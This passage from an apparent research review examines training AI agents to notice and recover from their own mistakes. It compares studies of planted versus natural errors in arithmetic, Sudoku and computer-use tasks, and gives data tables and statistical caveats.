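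They then cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained model continue. Some of the errors were planted, and others were natural, made by a copy of the model that had trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model recognized 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of the natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

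The planted errors were fairly realistic. For at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors that Wu, Kapur and colleagues checked, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. They conclude that the context of an error matters too, because a model makes its own errors in particular places.

To see why this could matter so much, suppose a model gets 90 of the 100 steps in a set of problems right and the other ten wrong. An error planted at random has a 90% chance of falling on a step the model gets right, where the model can spot it by comparing it with its own answer. The model's own errors all fall on the other ten steps, where its answer matches the error. This would also explain why the models often flagged their own mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

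Agents may do better than this, because an agent that opens the wrong file at least sees what is in it, whereas a wrong digit in a multiplication brings no feedback. The amount of training may also matter. Ye and colleagues got large gains from planted errors when they trained models from scratch, while these models saw only 40,000 examples. Getting a language model to write more natural errors is difficult, though. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried it, the model often announced that it was making a mistake, or made one that nobody would make.

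### What agents actually get wrong

Hu and colleagues compared the root causes of their six agents' failures with the mistakes in two existing training sets, AgentNet and GUI-Reflection. The figures for those two sets are estimates from 100 trajectories each.

| | CUA-Recovery | AgentNet | GUI-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mistakes | Agents' failed runs | People's demonstrations | Injection |
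| Execution errors | 19.1% | 84.3% | 71.2% |
| Turns before the error shows | 17 (median) | At most 1 | 0 |
| Average length of a run, in turns | 59.7 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

An execution error occurs when an agent intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, such as by clicking the wrong spot or mistyping a value. Errors of planning or perception, such as using records from the wrong year or misjudging how much of the task was done, made up 57.3% of the root causes of the agents' failures. In most of the rest, the run stopped too early or ran out of turns. Of the errors, 78.1% surfaced three or more turns after they occurred.

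Part of this contrast comes from how the mistakes were selected. CUA-Recovery counts only errors that the agent never undid. Agents also misclick, but misclicks are easy to see and repair, so they rarely become the root cause of a failure. Run length also contributes, since an error can't stay hidden for 17 turns in a four-turn run. The choice of categories matters a little too. Hu and colleagues classify actions that achieve nothing, 12.6% of the root causes, as perception errors. Counting them as execution errors would raise the share of execution errors to 31.7%, still far below the share in the other two sets.

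The selection also makes the comparison worth taking seriously, because agents need practice with the errors they fail to repair, and the older training sets contain few such errors.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, found a similar gap with different agents. They collected failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, located the root causes, and built 1,216 test cases in which an agent takes over no more than five turns after the mistake. On average, five strong agents completed 43.1% of tasks when the mistake was clicking the wrong button or menu item, 16.7% when it was misunderstanding the goal, and 12.7% when it was working on the wrong file, column or slide.

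Delay also lowered completion rates more clearly in this test than in CUA-Recovery, where the rates rose and fell unevenly. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one turn after the mistake and 33.5% when it took control five turns after. For OpenCUA-32B, the rates were 37.2% and 25.9%. Every agent was tested on all the cases, so these figures are less noisy than those from CUA-Recovery.

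### From a failed run to a demonstration of recovery

Hu and colleagues wanted to produce training data from real failures, so they needed tasks in which a program could locate where a run had gone wrong. They described each short task as a graph of operations and ran the graph to record the correct value at every point. They then chained tasks together by removing a number from the agent's instructions and making the agent get it from earlier work in another application, so that a mistake in the first task spreads into the next. As a check, they altered values in the middle of each chain and kept only the chains whose tests detected at least half of the alterations.

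Agents then attempted these longer tasks. For each failed run, the program compared the agent's work with the correct values to find the root cause, then cut the run at the same takeover depths as in the test. The student's base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continued from each cut with a hint. Applied to the yamllint bug, the hints would work roughly like this.

| Hint | What it would tell the model |
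|---|---|
| First | The decision to edit linter.py at turn 7 was wrong |
| Second | Also, linter.py contains no code that reads the setting |
| Third | Also, which edited lines need restoring |

The model had up to eight attempts with each of the three hints. If all 24 failed, a teacher model made one attempt with the most detailed hint. The first continuation that passed the final check became a training example, without its hint. The loss covered only that continuation, not the mistake or anything the agent built on it. This produced 8,577 recoveries from 377 tasks, averaging 60 turns.

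The hints told the model that wrote the recovery where the error was, but the student doesn't have them. Hu and colleagues delete text that repeats information from a hint, but a recovery that goes straight to the faulty record still shows the student a choice it may have no grounds for making. This is again the problem of an expert with hidden information, but it is milder because the history sometimes contains evidence of the error.

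The recoveries are also not all the student's own. The project's cost estimates include 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so the teacher could have written up to 39% of the examples.

### Recoveries compared with ordinary successes

After one pass through this data, the student detected more of the errors in its base model's failed runs and completed more tasks from a clean start. Any extra training on such tasks might have had the same effect, so to test whether practicing recovery helped, Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of the base model on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same number of tokens. MyPCBench is the set of 184 short tasks they used to build the longer ones, and Odysseys has 200 tasks on live websites. The completion measure is Pass@3, which the paper defines inconsistently, as noted earlier.

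| Training | Errors noticed | Inherited failures completed | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

On MyPCBench, successful runs account for 4.6 of the 15.3 points gained, and recoveries add the other 10.7. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, that difference is 2.6 standard errors. On Odysseys, recoveries lead successful runs by 6.5 points, or 1.4 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

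Odysseys is the fairer test, though, because the student had practiced on pieces of MyPCBench. Hu and colleagues used different workflows for training and testing, but they assembled all of them from MyPCBench tasks. The control had the same advantage, so the comparison between the student and the control is more trustworthy than the 24.5% itself. However, the control may have trained on easier workflows. Its successful runs could come only from workflows that some agent could complete, whereas the hints may have produced recoveries in workflows that no agent had completed.

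The student still rarely recovered completely. When it took over right after the error in one of its base model's failures, it completed 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or 25 turns after the error, it still completed none, although at 25 turns it noticed 29.0% of errors, up from 15.6%, and satisfied 14.3% of the grading criteria, up from 3.9%. Clean-start scores improved more than scores on inherited failures, probably partly because the inherited failures come only from long tasks that the base model had failed, while an ordinary run often contains small errors that are easier to repair.

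### People's mistakes compared with agents' mistakes

The control shows that recoveries help more in training than ordinary successes do, but it doesn't show that natural mistakes help more than injected ones. Bu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to testing that.

Their method grows a tree of attempts for each task, starting with four ordinary runs. In each of 32 further rounds, it extends one successful branch and one failed branch. On the successful side, it looks for a point where the agent is likely to go wrong, using the score

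$$f_i = (1 - r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of the agent's sampled actions at point $i$ that a judge model labels as sound. $V_i$ is the number of times the method has extended that point, $V_{p(i)}$ is the same count for the point before it, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. If the judge labels three of four sampled actions as unsound, the first term is 0.75. The second term favors points that the search has rarely extended.

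When a run failed, a model located the mistake, compared the run with neighboring branches and wrote advice. An agent then tried to recover from that state. The runs came from three agents working on 20,000 tasks. Judge models then picked out individual turns worth training on and marked those in which the agent reflected on an earlier error.

To compare sources of mistakes, Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four mixtures of 100,000 examples each. The human runs come from AgentNet. Each mixture that includes reflections has 10,000 of them.

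| Ordinary turns from | Reflections on mistakes by | Noticed the error | Completed the task after the error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| People | People | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| People | Agents | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents | Agents | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The second and third rows differ only in their reflections. Replacing reflections on people's mistakes with reflections on agents' mistakes raised completion after an error by 8 points. Each failure can appear in the test at four delays, so the 1,216 cases may amount to only about 304 independent ones, but even then the 8-point difference is 2.7 standard errors. The 2.7-point gain on OSWorld is about one standard error for a test of 369 tasks, although averaging over four runs makes the score somewhat more precise.

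The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of whose mistakes the training data contains, because the data differ in other ways too. The agents' mistakes take longer to surface, and their repairs come from a search guided by advice, while AgentNet's reflections comment on slips that a person had just made. The test cases also favor the agents' data, because OpenCUA-7B supplied training runs as well as some of the test failures.

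Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the repairs matter a great deal. When Bu and colleagues dropped the tree and ran the agents 36 times per task, again selecting 10,000 reflections, the trained model completed 12.1% of tasks after an error, barely more than the 11.5% it reached when all its data came from people. With four ordinary runs and 64 attempts at guided recovery, it completed 18.1%. Ordinary runs contain only the recoveries that agents manage unaided, so they probably teach little about errors that agents can't recover from alone.

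More reflection is not always better. The model did best when reflections made up 10% of the examples. At 30%, it scored 14.8% on OSWorld, worse than with no reflections at all, and even the final models sometimes wasted turns on needless checking. This does not necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues' results, even though every one of their examples was a recovery. Each example in the mixtures here is a single turn, while theirs are long continuations in which the agent repairs an error and then finishes the job, so much of their text is ordinary work.

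None of these studies compared training on injected mistakes with training on an equal amount of natural ones. The *GUI-Reflection* experiment described in the previous section used both, but it added the student's failed runs to the constructed mistakes, so the further gain could have come from the extra data.

### Other agents' mistakes and the student's own

Natural mistakes do not have to be the student's own. Bu and colleagues used mistakes made by three agents, none of which was the model they trained. Hu and colleagues collected failures from six agents, only one of which was the student's base model. That model supplied about a quarter of the states in their test set.

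Their results are weak evidence that it matters less than one might expect whether the practice mistakes are the agent's own. Right after an error, the trained student noticed 41.5% of the errors made by its base model and 45.3% of those made by EvoCUA-32B, but 25.0% of those made by Kimi-K3. The errors a stronger agent still makes may be subtler. When picking up Kimi-K3's failed attempts up to ten turns after the error, the student also completed more of them than Kimi-K3 did. Hu and colleagues read this as transfer between agents, but the same six agents supplied the training failures, so the student was not tested on mistakes from a new agent. The comparison with Kimi-K3 also uses tasks chosen because Kimi-K3 had failed them, which favors any other model.

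*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does use the student's own mistakes. It builds a tree of the student's attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores more where earlier attempts look promising. The student reads one of its failed runs and marks the first error it can recognize. From there, the method switches to a neighboring successful branch that starts from the same point in the tree, and the student trains on the spliced run. If the student opened linter.py at turn 6 but recognizes an error only in its edit at turn 7, the correction comes after the edit. Correcting the run there keeps the demonstration within the student's ability. But the successful branch never contained the bad edit, so the splice makes sense only if the mistake left the environment unchanged or something undoes it first.

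Yuan and colleagues repeat the process with the improved student and report a gain of 5.59% over other methods in three interactive environments. That gain is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the mistakes being the student's own.

*OpenMobile* (2026) compared four ways of collecting runs for agents that operate phones: using the expert alone, retraining the student on its own successes, switching randomly between student and expert, and switching to the expert when the student makes an error. The last produced the best agent, which the paper attributes to more examples of recovery. This supports Lauffer's suggestion of calling in the expert when the student goes off track, though here too the comparison doesn't separate the effect of when the expert steps in from the effect of whose mistakes are in the data.

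### When the student outgrows its old mistakes

Even practice data built from the student's own mistakes goes out of date, because training on it changes which mistakes the student makes. Suppose a student makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 turns, and its practice data covers the kinds of mistake that account for 80 of them. If training removes 60 of the covered mistakes and none of the uncovered ones, the student now makes 40 mistakes, and the data covers only half of them instead of 80%. A second pass over the same data would give the student practice only on that half.

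Models do change this much between versions. Duan and colleagues counted about half as many errors per run for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means that many of the mistakes collected from the older model would have no counterpart in the newer one. But those two models differ by far more than a round of fine-tuning, and error counts don't show whether the remaining errors are of the same kinds.

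*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) criticizes training sets that developers build in advance on these grounds. It instead simulates errors inside the reinforcement-learning loop, so that they can match the student's current weaknesses. DAgger and *Agent-R* address the same problem by collecting new runs after each round.

None of these studies measured the ageing directly. Hu and colleagues could have done so by running their trained student on the test workflows, sorting its new failures by type, and testing whether it could recover from them. They tested it only on failures of its base model and of two other agents. The student completed none of the base model's tasks in which the error surfaced after 20 turns or more. If most of its new failures also surface that late, training on more recoveries of the same kind may not help it much.
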